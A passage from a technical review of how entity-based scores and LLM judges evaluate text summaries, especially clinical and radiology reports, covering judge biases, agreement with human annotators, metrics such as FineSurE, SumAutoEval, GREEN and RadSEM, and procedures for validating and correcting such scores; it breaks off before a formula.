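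| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

"Hard" here means above the group's median hardness. Factual consistency with the article was the hardest quality for the judges to grade, although it is also the quality closest to what an entity score measures. Coherence looks easier for judges than for people, but low hardness only means that the judges' grades were predictable, which could happen if they all made the same mistake.

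When model judges disagree about a summary's consistency, it makes sense to send the summary to a person, who may find it easy to grade. Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for judges, with modest success (a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). For consistency, the number of digits and the number of negations in the summary were among the most useful predictors. Many entity lists leave out both, so an entity score may not help much in the cases where it would be most useful to a judge.

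### Position, length and authorship

Pakull and colleagues measured *position bias* by showing each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed the judge's choice in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. MedGemma 27B, a Google model with extra medical training, was the least stable. It agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 48%.

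The audit's evidence for *length bias*, a preference for longer texts, is less direct. On the summaries of medical reports, gpt-oss-120b graded "succinct" 1.31 points higher than the experts did on average, and "thorough" 0.48 points lower. Pakull and colleagues consider this consistent with length bias, because the judge seems lenient about wordiness but strict about missing detail. But they didn't compare longer and shorter versions of the same summary. The judge also graded accuracy 0.66 points too high, so general leniency probably explains part of the result for "succinct".

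Many researchers also worry about *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to human-written ones, even when people preferred the human ones. In the audit, experts favoured the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the one written by a Qwen model in 7.4%, with the rest tied. Gpt-oss-120b favoured the Qwen summary in 33.7%. Other judges were more likely than the Qwen model to switch their choice to the machine-written text. The judges therefore seem to prefer machine-written text in general, not just their own.

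In the pilot study, a judge's leniency could be mistaken for self-preference. The Qwen judge gave summaries by a larger Qwen model an average of 5.0 for relevance, while Mistral gave them 4.4 and the experts 3.8. But the Qwen judge also graded the other models' summaries more generously than Mistral did. (The follow-up paper lists the pilot's expert averages under different model names, with 2.6 for Qwen, so one of the papers must have the labels wrong.) Croxford and colleagues found no sign of self-preference in GPT-4o, which graded its own summaries more strictly than Mixtral 8x22B graded them, by at least a point on 55% of the grades.

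### When judges confuse the criteria

A judge can detect a real fault but take points off for the wrong criterion. In the pilot study, a summary stated that the patient's age was not specified, although the record gave it as 77. The judge detected the error but lowered the grade for grammar and terminology. It did the same when a summary described a patient's condition as serious without any basis in the record. When a summary contained made-up smoking and drinking habits, the judge lowered the grade for redundancy.

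A hospital that reads only the hallucination grade will miss errors like these. Averaging all the grades would capture some of the penalty but mix factual errors with matters of style. The pilot study's low correlations for single criteria may partly come from this confusion.

The size of the scale can also affect a grade. Borisov and colleagues had Mistral grade one summary for completeness on four scales, and it gave 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7, and 4 out of 10. Its explanations mentioned the same faults each time, so the inconsistency was in how it converted those faults into a grade.

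### A grade compared with a list

A judge can consider relations, negation and coherence, but it can still miss errors. In the pilot study, the judge missed an error in a summary that changed a patient's temperature from a normal 36.6 °C to a fever of 39.0 °C. An entity score that counted measurements could have caught it. Experts found hallucinations in nine of the 30 summaries by the larger Qwen model, and each judge caught only two.

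Judges may also be poor at noticing omissions. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five older open models checked 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Average accuracy was 0.95 for inappropriate or incorrect content but 0.68 for missing content. The first figure probably overstates the models' ability, since serious errors were rare and a model could score well by never reporting one. Calculating entity recall, by contrast, also produces a list of the missing entities.

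However, an entity score cannot detect that a summary contradicts itself. In another study in the same review, Brake and Schaaf had Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, check whether the sections of 40 generated medical notes agreed with each other. Its agreement with human reviewers, measured by kappa, was 1.00 on the patient's gender and 0.79 on age, but only 0.32 on body parts. A list that combines the entities from all sections would lose most of these contradictions.

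A judge's written explanation can help locate an error, but it may also be wrong. GPT-4o gave one summary 5 for synthesis and praised its integration of the medical themes. The physicians' median was 2, and o3-mini also gave it 2 because it only loosely grouped separate statements. To dispute such a grade, a doctor has to reread the whole summary, whereas an entity list can be checked line by line.

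Some methods combine the strengths of both. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, which works much like FActScore but checks each statement against the patient's record. Checking whole statements preserves the relations and negations within them and shows which ones failed. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* instead starts from key facts chosen by clinicians, and several models vote on whether the summary includes each one. A doctor can check the resulting list, which is limited to facts that matter, but a summary could include every key fact and still contain invented ones.

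## How well extraction-based scores agree with human annotators

Researchers usually test a summary score by comparing it with human judgments. But people disagree with each other, and how much depends on what they are judging.

### How much people agree with each other

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short hotel "highlights" that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Two crowd workers annotated each of the 496 highlights, marking any part that the description didn't mention, that took something out of context, or that contradicted the description. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025).

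The table gives the F1 between pairs of annotators. "Overlap" counts two marks as a match if they share some text, and "type" also requires the same error type.

| Pair | Shorter descriptions, overlap | Shorter, overlap and type | Longer descriptions, overlap | Longer, overlap and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second person | 0.284 | 0.106 | 0.340 | 0.199 |
| First person and GPT-4o | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.092 |
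| Second person and GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.104 | 0.263 | 0.082 |
| First person and Gemma 3 | 0.197 | 0.074 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Second person and Gemma 3 | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.162 | 0.039 |

Schmidtová and colleagues' conclusion that no model reached the human baseline is true only for the longer descriptions. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it marked 298 errors, about twice as many as either group of people, while Gemma 3 marked only 93.

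The human baseline is low partly because many of the annotators were careless. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight about a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. When experts at the hotel company reviewed 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 weren't errors. A model that found all and only the real errors would also have had a low F1 against these annotations.

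The study also used 120 highlights, each checked for errors by about 20 attentive people. The share of a highlight's words that also appear in the description correlated at 0.63 with their judgments. Counting only nouns, the closest of these measures to an entity score, lowered the correlation to 0.41. Counting only adjectives gave 0.55, so much of the useful information was in words other than nouns.

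People agree more when the question is narrower. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives agreement figures for two sets of news summaries, each with three annotators. In FRANK, the annotators looked for factual errors in each sentence and agreed with a kappa of 0.58. In REALSumm, the annotators decided whether a summary contained each fact on a prepared list, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.66.

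### SumAutoEval on medical notes

The most direct comparison between an extraction-based score and human labels comes from Yuan, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluate Summarization in Fine-Granularity*. Their metric, SumAutoEval, extracts what they call entities, but these are short phrases with one key point each, so they are closer to atomic facts. A language model extracts them in three steps:

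1. It splits the note into phrases. For example, "A and B are both normal when C happens" becomes "A is normal when C happens" and "B is normal when C happens".
2. It checks its list and merges phrases that mean little alone, such as a date without its event.
3. It finds the passage in the note that supports each phrase and deletes any phrase without support.

To measure completeness, the model checks the generated note for each reference entity using three prompts, which ask whether the entity is present, whether the note covers the concept, and whether the note contains enough material to support it. Each can be answered yes, no, partially or contradict. The majority answer is usually used, and if there is no agreement the answer is no. A yes earns one point and a partial match half a point, and the score is the total divided by the number of reference entities.

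Yuan and colleagues varied the prompt's wording because repeating the same prompt often produced an identical answer. The "contradict" option improves on GPT-F1, whose matcher can only detect whether a concept is present.

To score correctness, the model checks each entity in the generated note against both the reference note and the consultation transcript, so a true detail that the reference omits doesn't have to count as an error. The metric also checks whether each entity is in the right section, which the paper calls organization, and whether the writing is awkward or ungrammatical.

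The test used 30 notes that GPT-4 wrote from real doctor-patient conversations. People labelled the entities, and the table shows the kappa between their labels and those from each automatic method. The GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet models date from 2024.

| Judgment | ROUGE-1 | SumAutoEval with Claude Sonnet | SumAutoEval with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
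| Organization | – | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Readability | – | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The gap in agreement between completeness and correctness could matter a lot in practice. Suppose the human annotators and the model each mark 20 of 100 reference entities as missing from a note. With a kappa of 0.81, they would agree on about 17 of the 20. If they each mark 5 of 100 generated entities as wrong, with a kappa of 0.54 they would agree on only about 3 of the 5. The paper doesn't give the real proportions, so these counts are only illustrative.

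In Yuan and colleagues' own results, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.59 for completeness and from 0.54 to 0.41 for correctness. This counts against their claim that the scores stay stable when the prompt or model changes. Voting across the three prompts can reduce the effects of wording, but all three go to the same model, so voting can't correct a weakness that affects all three answers.

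The results also call for caution because all the notes came from one summarizer and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels contained quite a few errors, which they give as their reason for reporting kappa instead of precision and recall, but kappa doesn't correct wrong labels either.

They also compared scores for whole notes, but only for organization and readability. For organization, SumAutoEval's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.98, compared with 0.92 for G-Eval, the LLM judge. The reviewers had based their scores on the entity labels, which probably raised SumAutoEval's correlation. For readability, the correlations were only 0.05 for SumAutoEval and 0.27 for G-Eval.

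### Removing the human scores that disagreed

Yuan and colleagues also tested SumAutoEval with GPT-4 on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. They built the reference list from entities that appeared in at least five human-written summaries of the same article. They then removed cases where they judged the human score to be wrong and recalculated the correlations.

| Metric | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
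|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| SumAutoEval | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| G-Eval, after removals | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SumAutoEval, after removals | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Before any cases were removed, SumAutoEval was slightly ahead on consistency and clearly behind on relevance. Removing about ten cases put it ahead on relevance as well.

The higher figures are weak evidence because the metric's own results influenced which cases were removed, and deleting any metric's largest disagreements with the experts raises its correlation with them. For coherence, the researchers examined expert ratings that didn't match SumAutoEval's and decided that the experts were often wrong. Some of those ratings may well have been wrong, but nobody seems to have checked the cases where SumAutoEval and the experts agreed, where some ratings could be wrong too.

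G-Eval's results support this explanation. If the deleted relevance ratings had been plainly wrong, removing them should have helped both metrics, but SumAutoEval rose from 0.54 to 0.70 while G-Eval stayed at 0.67.

Even before the removals, Yuan and colleagues used only summaries on which the experts' ratings were fairly consistent, apparently one for each of the 100 articles. G-Eval averages about 0.61 on this subset, compared with 0.514 in its original test on all 1,600 summaries, so the subset was probably easier to score. With so few summaries, SumAutoEval's lead of 0.65 to 0.61 on consistency could easily be due to chance.

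### Key facts and atomic facts

FineSurE, the metric developed by Song and colleagues, uses key facts, which are short sentences with one important piece of information and at most two or three entities. People can write the list, or a language model can extract it. A model then decides which key facts the summary contains and which sentences they are in. Separately, it checks each sentence of the summary for factual errors. This produces three scores:

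- Completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts
- Conciseness = sentences containing a key fact / all sentences
- Faithfulness = sentences without a factual error / all sentences

In the paper's example, a three-sentence summary contains three of four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences contain a key fact, so conciseness is about 67%. Only one is free of errors, so faithfulness is 33%.

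Song and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, to score completeness and conciseness on REALSumm, which has 2,500 summaries from 25 systems. The table shows how these scores correlate with human scores for single summaries and for the ranking of the systems.

| Metric | Completeness, summaries | Completeness, systems | Conciseness, summaries | Conciseness, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, human key facts | 0.688 | 0.949 | 0.505 | 0.880 |
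| FineSurE, machine key facts | 0.571 | 0.905 | 0.438 | 0.911 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.387 | 0.332 |
| G-Eval | 0.314 | 0.908 | 0.314 | 0.582 |

Replacing the human key facts with ones extracted by GPT-4 lowered the correlation for single summaries from 0.688 to 0.571. The matching method was the same, so the drop comes from the key facts themselves. A team that has a model extract all the key facts can expect a correlation closer to 0.571.

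Even that figure may make FineSurE look too good relative to G-Eval. The human scores count key facts, as FineSurE does, whereas Song and colleagues used G-Eval's grades for relevance and coherence as substitutes for completeness and conciseness. They report, however, that FineSurE stayed well ahead when they adapted G-Eval's prompts to the task.

The choice of model made a large difference here too. With human key facts, the correlation for completeness was 0.509 with GPT-3.5, 0.691 with GPT-4o and 0.755 with Llama 3 70B. These figures leave out summaries for which the model gave unusable output, which were a quarter of the summaries for GPT-3.5 and 8% for Llama.

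On faithfulness, checking every sentence, as FineSurE does, had no clear advantage over asking for one grade, as G-Eval does. In FRANK, the correlation with human annotations for single summaries was 0.833 for FineSurE and 0.841 for G-Eval. QAFactEval, an older method that generates questions and checks the answers, also reached 0.841. These correlations are high, but FRANK combines two kinds of news summary, and in one of them, the BBC set, older systems made errors in about three-quarters of their summaries. A metric could get a fairly high correlation in FRANK just by distinguishing the two kinds.

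FineSurE was less reliable at identifying the type of error. GPT-4-turbo chose the correct category out of seven 42% of the time on average, and 64% of the time for errors involving entities. With GPT-4o, these figures were 53% and 69%.

*EVA-Score* (2024) describes a metric for summaries of long documents. The metric extracts atomic facts from the generated summary and the reference. Some of these facts overlap. For example, "she moved to Paris in 1990" repeats "she moved to Paris" and adds a date. The metric puts such facts in a chain and tests only the new part of each, so a summary doesn't get credit for the move twice. It also adds relationships that span several sentences and then calculates precision, recall and F1.

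In a test on 50 summaries, the correlation with human scores was 0.710 for EVA-Score, 0.583 for FineSurE and 0.308 for a grade from GPT-4. Like EVA-Score, the human annotators listed atomic facts, compared the lists and calculated F1. The result therefore shows that a program can reproduce this procedure fairly well, but not that the procedure measures what readers want from a summary. The comparison also put FineSurE at a disadvantage, because the researchers used its faithfulness score, which doesn't measure coverage of the reference.

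In a second test, which is more informative on that point, annotators chose the better of two summaries, considering fluency and consistency as well as information. *EVA-Score* reports that its metric matched their choice 79% of the time, compared with 75% for FineSurE and 57% for ROUGE-1.

The paper's figures for human agreement are hard to interpret. It reports an intraclass correlation of 0.999 and an ordinary correlation of 0.814 between annotators. These can't both describe the same pairs of scores, because two raters with a correlation of 0.814 can have an intraclass correlation of at most about 0.90.

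### Why system-level figures look better

On REALSumm, G-Eval's correlation with human annotators for completeness was 0.314 across individual summaries and 0.908 across systems. On FRANK, ROUGE-2's correlation rose similarly, from 0.384 to 0.947. The system-level correlations are higher mainly because averaging each system's scores reduces noise.

Suppose a metric and the human raters agree only about the average quality of each system. The systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. Single scores scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently for the metric and the people. The correlation across single summaries is then:

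5² / (5² + 20²) = 0.06

Averaging 100 summaries per system reduces the scatter from 20 points to 2, so the correlation across systems is:

5² / (5² + 2²) = 0.86

This metric would be useful for choosing a summarizer and almost useless for deciding which patient's summary a doctor should check.

System-level figures are also less certain, because a study with thousands of summaries may have only a few systems. Katwe and colleagues report a system-level correlation of 0.66 for CHI, their combined score for entities, relations and quantities, on the 16 systems in SummEval. ROUGE-1 reached 0.53. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n systems comes from transforming r, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and transforming back:

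- atanh(0.66) = 0.79, with a standard error of 1/√(16 − 3) = 0.28
- 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.28 gives a range from 0.25 to 1.34
- Transforming back with tanh gives 0.24 to 0.87

ROUGE-1's 0.53 is well within that range. Both metrics scored the same 16 systems, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference than this interval suggests, but Katwe and colleagues report a paired test only between CHI and its components.

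CHI's correlation with human ratings was 0.66 at the system level but 0.084 for single summaries. Part of the gap arises because the system-level figure uses the average of four human ratings, while the summary-level figure uses only the consistency rating. With consistency alone, the system-level correlation is 0.25. There is also little variation in the consistency ratings to predict, since 81.6% of the summaries received the highest possible score.

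The entity part of CHI had a system-level correlation of 0.62 with relevance but only 0.15 with consistency, even though the index is meant to detect invented entities. This may be because the index also compares each summary with a reference, as ROUGE-1 does. ROUGE-1 had nearly the same correlations, at 0.61 and 0.16.

Averaging scores by system doesn't always improve agreement with human annotators much. MiniCheck, which tests whether the source supports each sentence, had a correlation of 0.380 with the consistency ratings of single summaries, far above CHI's. Across systems, its correlation with the average human rating was only 0.41. Seven of the 16 systems had a perfect MiniCheck score, so the metric couldn't rank those seven against each other.

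EVA-Score's rank correlation of 1.0 is the most impressive system-level result, but also the one that deserves the most caution. The paper doesn't give the number of systems, but every rank correlation in its table is a value that four systems would produce. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would score 1.0 one time in 24. EVA-Score's Pearson correlation across systems was 0.975, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.22 to almost 1 if there were four systems.

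A ranking of so few systems is unstable. Among the other metrics in the same table, for example, FineSurE had the second-highest correlation for single summaries but a rank correlation of only 0.4 across systems, while ROUGE-1 had 0.8.

### Radiology reports

In radiology, researchers have compared entity scores with specialists' error counts. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare a generated report with a reference, using 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had annotated. The model lists the matching findings and the errors, such as missing findings, false findings, and findings with the wrong location or severity. The score is then:

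GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

GREEN is similar to an entity score but stricter. If a report has four correct findings, omits one and invents one, precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80. If both errors are significant, GREEN is 4/6, or 0.67.

Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 generated reports. Ostmeier and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

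| Metric | Kendall's tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.56–0.69 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.49–0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.40–0.56 |

RadGraph F1, the entity score in this comparison, did no better than ROUGE-L. The paper's text says that GREEN significantly outperformed RadGraph F1, but it gives RadGraph F1's tau as 0.47 (interval 0.39 to 0.55), while the table gives 0.57. With the table's figure, the intervals for GREEN and RadGraph F1 overlap. The figures for agreement between radiologists also conflict, with 0.81 in the table and a range of 0.48 to 0.64 in the text, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement GREEN has.

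In another test, two radiologists chose the better of two reports for each of 100 X-rays. When they agreed, GREEN made the same choice 62% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 75%, so it may have done no better than chance.

Newer data are less favourable to all these metrics. In *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists labelled errors in 624 reports from three more recent report generators. A good metric should have a negative tau with these error counts, because a higher score should mean fewer errors. GREEN had a tau of −0.183, equivalent to ordering about 59% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. RadGraph F1 had −0.011, with an interval that included zero. CheXbert F1, which compares a fixed list of findings, had +0.074, so reports with higher scores tended to have slightly more errors.

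One reason may be that the newer reports contained few serious errors. Xu and colleagues mention just over 450 significant errors, fewer than one per report, which leaves few differences for a metric to rank. If current summarizers also make few errors, correlations from older studies will overstate how well a score can compare those summarizers.

*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the matching of statements that contradict each other. GPT-5 rewrites both reports as sentences with one finding each and pairs the sentences that agree. It is not allowed to pair sentences that couldn't both be true. A program then calculates separate F1 scores for abnormal and normal findings, and the final score weights them at 0.9 and 0.1.

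In one example, the generated report denies two abnormalities that the reference describes, a mild curvature of the spine and a prominent aortic knob (part of the main artery's outline on an X-ray). A plain entity list could match both, because both reports mention them. RadSEM counts four matched abnormal findings and two missed ones, so the abnormal F1 is 8/10, or 0.80. Of the normal findings, 15 match and the two denials don't, so the normal F1 is 30/32, or 0.94. The final score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.81.

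Yang and colleagues made five versions of each of 2,448 reports, ranging from a harmless rewording to one with every statement reversed. RadSEM ranked all five in the right order for 81.9% of reports. RaTEScore, which extracts medical entities and compares them by meaning, did so for 22.4%, and GREEN for 5.3%. A second test checked whether each metric scored a paraphrase above a sentence with the opposite meaning. RadSEM did so in 597 of 599 cases, GREEN in 587 and RaTEScore in 374.

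These results show that the rule against contradictions works on planted errors, but they don't measure agreement with radiologists. The test also suited RadSEM. Yang and colleagues split the reports using RadSEM's own rules before adding the errors, and GPT-5 wrote up the altered reports and also did the metric's rewriting and matching. GREEN may have been at a disadvantage because the reports included some on CT and MRI scans. RadGraph F1 wasn't in the comparison.

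Yang and colleagues argue that radiologists' ratings are informative but not sufficient, because they depend on the rubric and on which errors each reader thinks matter. That is a fair reason not to treat one rating as the truth, but planted errors can't show whether radiologists would agree with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or with how much credit RadSEM gives for a partial match.

### Presence, correctness and importance

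Extraction-based scores agree most with human annotators when the task is to judge whether a text contains a stated item. SumAutoEval's highest kappa with GPT-4o was for this task. When FineSurE used a GPT-4 model to match human key facts to summaries, its alpha with the human labels was 0.65, almost the same as the 0.66 among the annotators.

The radiology labels show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues compared reports on the same X-ray and calculated a separate tau for each kind of significant error. For omitted findings, tau was −0.503 for CheXbert F1, −0.250 for GREEN and −0.512 for SRR-BERT, which checks a longer list of findings. No metric had a reliable correlation with false findings, wrong locations or wrong severity. GREEN did best on false findings, with a tau of −0.082 and an interval from −0.198 to 0.030.

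Agreement on correctness is therefore weaker, apart from the high figures on FRANK, where errors were common. Newer evaluations don't clearly change this for entity scores. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries from five domains. ROUGE and similar metrics correlated weakly or negatively with those ratings, and LLM judges did much better. But their advantage was greatest for linguistic quality, which an entity list doesn't measure.

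Even when entities are extracted and matched accurately, it is hard to decide which ones are important. The doctors who reviewed GPT-F1's summaries preferred one system two to one although the scores were almost equal, and SumAutoEval's lower correlation with relevance ratings may have a similar cause. The SummEval experts had seen one randomly chosen reference summary, while SumAutoEval used entities that several references shared, so the experts' ratings and SumAutoEval's scores could reasonably reflect different ideas of what a summary should include. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out two articles for which no entity appeared in five of the human-written summaries.

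## How to validate and correct an entity score before relying on it

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) analysed the evaluation methods in 3,334 papers on text generation. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used an LLM judge, but only 16% compared one with human judgments. An entity score also needs to be compared with human judgments, and it needs some extra tests because the extractor and the matcher can fail separately.

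### Agreeing on the right answers

The first step is to write guidelines that define an entity. They should list the entity types and settle doubtful cases, such as whether "nausea and vomiting" is one entity or two, whether doses and durations count, and whether "abdominal pain" matches "lower abdominal pain". Without these rules, reviewers can't tell extraction errors from differences of opinion.

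Small batches are enough to find gaps in the guidelines. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of clinical researchers who extract data from patient records, one participant checked prompts five cases at a time. But five cases are too few to estimate the error rate well. An extractor that gets 45% of cases wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting all five right (0.55⁵).

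Next, two people label the same sample independently, without seeing the model's output. Their disagreements show where the guidelines are unclear, and their level of agreement helps interpret the model's errors. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), two experienced clinical abstractors answered questions about patients' records and agreed on about 98% of them. They then settled their differences, and a language model's answers exactly matched their final answers 87% of the time. Since the abstractors rarely disagreed, most of the mismatches were probably the model's mistakes rather than matters of opinion.

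Labelling takes a lot of time, especially when the units are small. In *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) evaluated an assistant that answers questions about company documents. They considered checking its answers fact by fact, but people found listing the facts extremely laborious, and language models missed about half of them. They labelled whole sentences instead.

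### Measuring the extractor and the matcher

To test the extractor, a team compares the extractor's lists with the human ones and calculates its precision and recall. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for this step in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, which used fixed rules and two Gemini models to turn 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. They stopped changing the system before three doctors validated it, so they couldn't tune the prompts to the test cases. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for important test results to 99.8% for allergies.

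The doctors reviewed the extracted entities next to the original text. This is faster than listing them from scratch, but someone who has seen the model's list may overlook what it left out. For at least part of the sample, people should list the entities themselves.

To test the matcher for recall, a person reads the generated summary and decides whether each entity in the reference appears in it. Comparing these decisions with the matcher's gives the matcher's sensitivity and specificity. For precision, the person checks whether each entity in the generated summary appears in the comparison text.

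The person validating the score should check the text itself, even if the matcher only compares lists. Suppose the generated summary mentions a fever but the extractor misses it, so the matcher finds no match. A person who checked only the extractor's list would not see this error, and the measured sensitivity would be too high.

The team should calculate all these rates separately for each summarization system, because a ranking can reverse if the model makes more errors on one system's summaries than on another's. Rates for each type of entity are also useful. In *An ambiguity taxonomy*, the model's accuracy was 89.6% across all answers but 84.0% when each of the 232 questions counted equally, so it must have done worse on the less common questions. It was much better at identifying medications and events than at answering questions that required clinical interpretation.

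### Planting known errors

A planted-error test changes a correct summary in a known way and checks whether the score changes as expected. The team should write down the expected change first, as *Information Satisfaction* (2026) does for five kinds of edit. The table shows four edits to an exact copy of the text about Maria, which has seven entities, or eight if doses count.

| Edit | Expected precision | Expected recall | Likely fault if the score differs |
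|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "She has no chest pain" | 6/6 | 6/7 | The matcher accepts absent entities |
| Change "Ana" to "Eva" | 6/7 | 6/7 | The matcher accepts wrong names |
| Change 500 mg to 5,000 mg, with doses counted | 7/8 | 7/8 | The extractor drops doses, or the matcher ignores numbers |
| Change "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen" | 7/7 | 7/7 | The matcher rejects synonyms |

*Information Satisfaction* makes each edit larger in steps and calculates *monotonicity*, the share of steps at which the score moves in the expected direction. Suppose a team deletes one entity at a time and recall goes from 1.00 to 0.86, stays at 0.86, and then falls to 0.71. Recall falls at two of the three steps, so monotonicity is 0.67. For edits that shouldn't affect the score, the paper allows changes of less than 5% of the original score.

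A metric tested only on large errors can look better than it is. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) ranked several versions of each answer from most to least accurate and found that some metrics were less sensitive to subtle errors. Validation should therefore include summaries with a single small mistake.

*GO FIGURE* (2020), an early study of this kind of testing, also considers the ends of the scale. A text compared with itself should score about 1, and an empty summary should score about 0. The first check takes very little effort and would reveal a rule for empty lists like the one that limited Concept F1 to 0.63.

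Testing the score on harmless edits is just as important. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that kept the facts the same, such as replacing words with synonyms. All six metrics they tested, which compare a summary with its source, were sensitive to at least some of the edits. UniEval, which answers questions about a summary's quality, failed on logically equivalent negations in all three datasets. In a similar test, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that only a grader based on ChatGPT consistently distinguished real corrections from harmless rewording. None of these metrics counts entities, but an entity score could easily have the same problem if the extractor lists "fever" for "no fever" but "afebrile" when the summary uses that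 synonym instead.

Someone should read the edited summaries, because the edits can go wrong. In *BUMP* (2022), annotators had to add one error of a specified type to each summary. One of them changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, which was not the type of error requested. The article also mentions 250 kilograms of cocaine, so a matcher looking only for the number 250 would wrongly accept the new value.

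Software can also plant the errors. *PlainQAFact* (2025) tested its metric on plain-language medical summaries, once with entities replaced by other UMLS terms and once with errors inserted by GPT-4o. The metric distinguished good summaries from altered ones about equally well in both tests, scoring 90.2 and 93.8 on a scale where 50 is chance. The intervals overlap, so the method of planting errors may not have mattered much here.

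Planted errors are usually easier to detect than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge checking clinical notes for false statements scored 0.939 on planted errors but 0.827 on a set curated by physicians. The judge detected more omissions in real notes from commercial products, but it also raised many more false alarms. Planted errors can therefore reveal faults in a metric, but the metric's sensitivity and specificity should be measured on real summaries.

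### Repeated runs and human scores

The team should then run the scorer several times on the same summaries, first with the same prompt and then with reworded versions. If the gap between two systems is smaller than the variation in scores across these runs, the score can't establish which system is better.

Repeated runs can show that a score is stable, but not that it is accurate. When Yang, Hou and Yang had the smallest Qwen3 model judge the LLMBar pairs, a majority vote of five runs raised accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. The runs mostly made the same mistakes, and an entity scorer can likewise miss the same drug every time.

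The last test compares the score with human ratings of whole summaries from the task at hand. If the extractor and matcher are accurate but the score still doesn't match doctors' ratings, the metric is probably counting the wrong things or giving a patient's home town the same weight as an allergy, which more labels for the matcher wouldn't fix.

The raters should judge the specific quality that the score should measure, such as whether important information is missing, because agreement on one criterion doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that LLM judges had moderately high correlations with people on overall quality, but typical correlations of about 0.4 or less on fluency and coherence. A small sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 50 summaries, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68.

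### How many labels a team needs

If a checker is right on a share q of n independent cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

Schwethelm and colleagues used this formula to plan their validation. They assumed an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of at most 6 points, which requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06², or 171 cases per section. Two doctors labelled 50 of these, and one doctor labelled each of the other 121. For ten sections, this came to 13,744 decisions about single items.

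Now suppose a matcher correctly rejects 80% of absent entities:

| Labelled absent entities | Correctly rejected | Specificity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.69–0.91 |
| 250 | 200 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.75–0.85 |

Five times as many labels make the interval a little less than half as wide.

Finding enough absent entities can take many labels when the summaries are good. If true recall is 0.90, only one reference entity in ten is absent from the summary, so a team has to label about 500 entities to find 50 absent ones and about 2,500 to find 250. At a recall of 0.60, it has to label about 125 to find 50 and about 625 to find 250.

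Two shortcuts overstate specificity. The first is to label only the entities that the matcher rejected. This sample excludes every false acceptance, so the measured specificity is always 1. The second is to use entities from other patients' records. Most of these would be absent from the summary, but they are much easier to reject than "abdominal pain" when the summary says "lower abdominal pain".

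### Correcting for matcher errors

Once a team knows its matcher's error rates, it can estimate what the score would have been without those errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which inverts the Rogan–Gladen relationship between observed and true scores:

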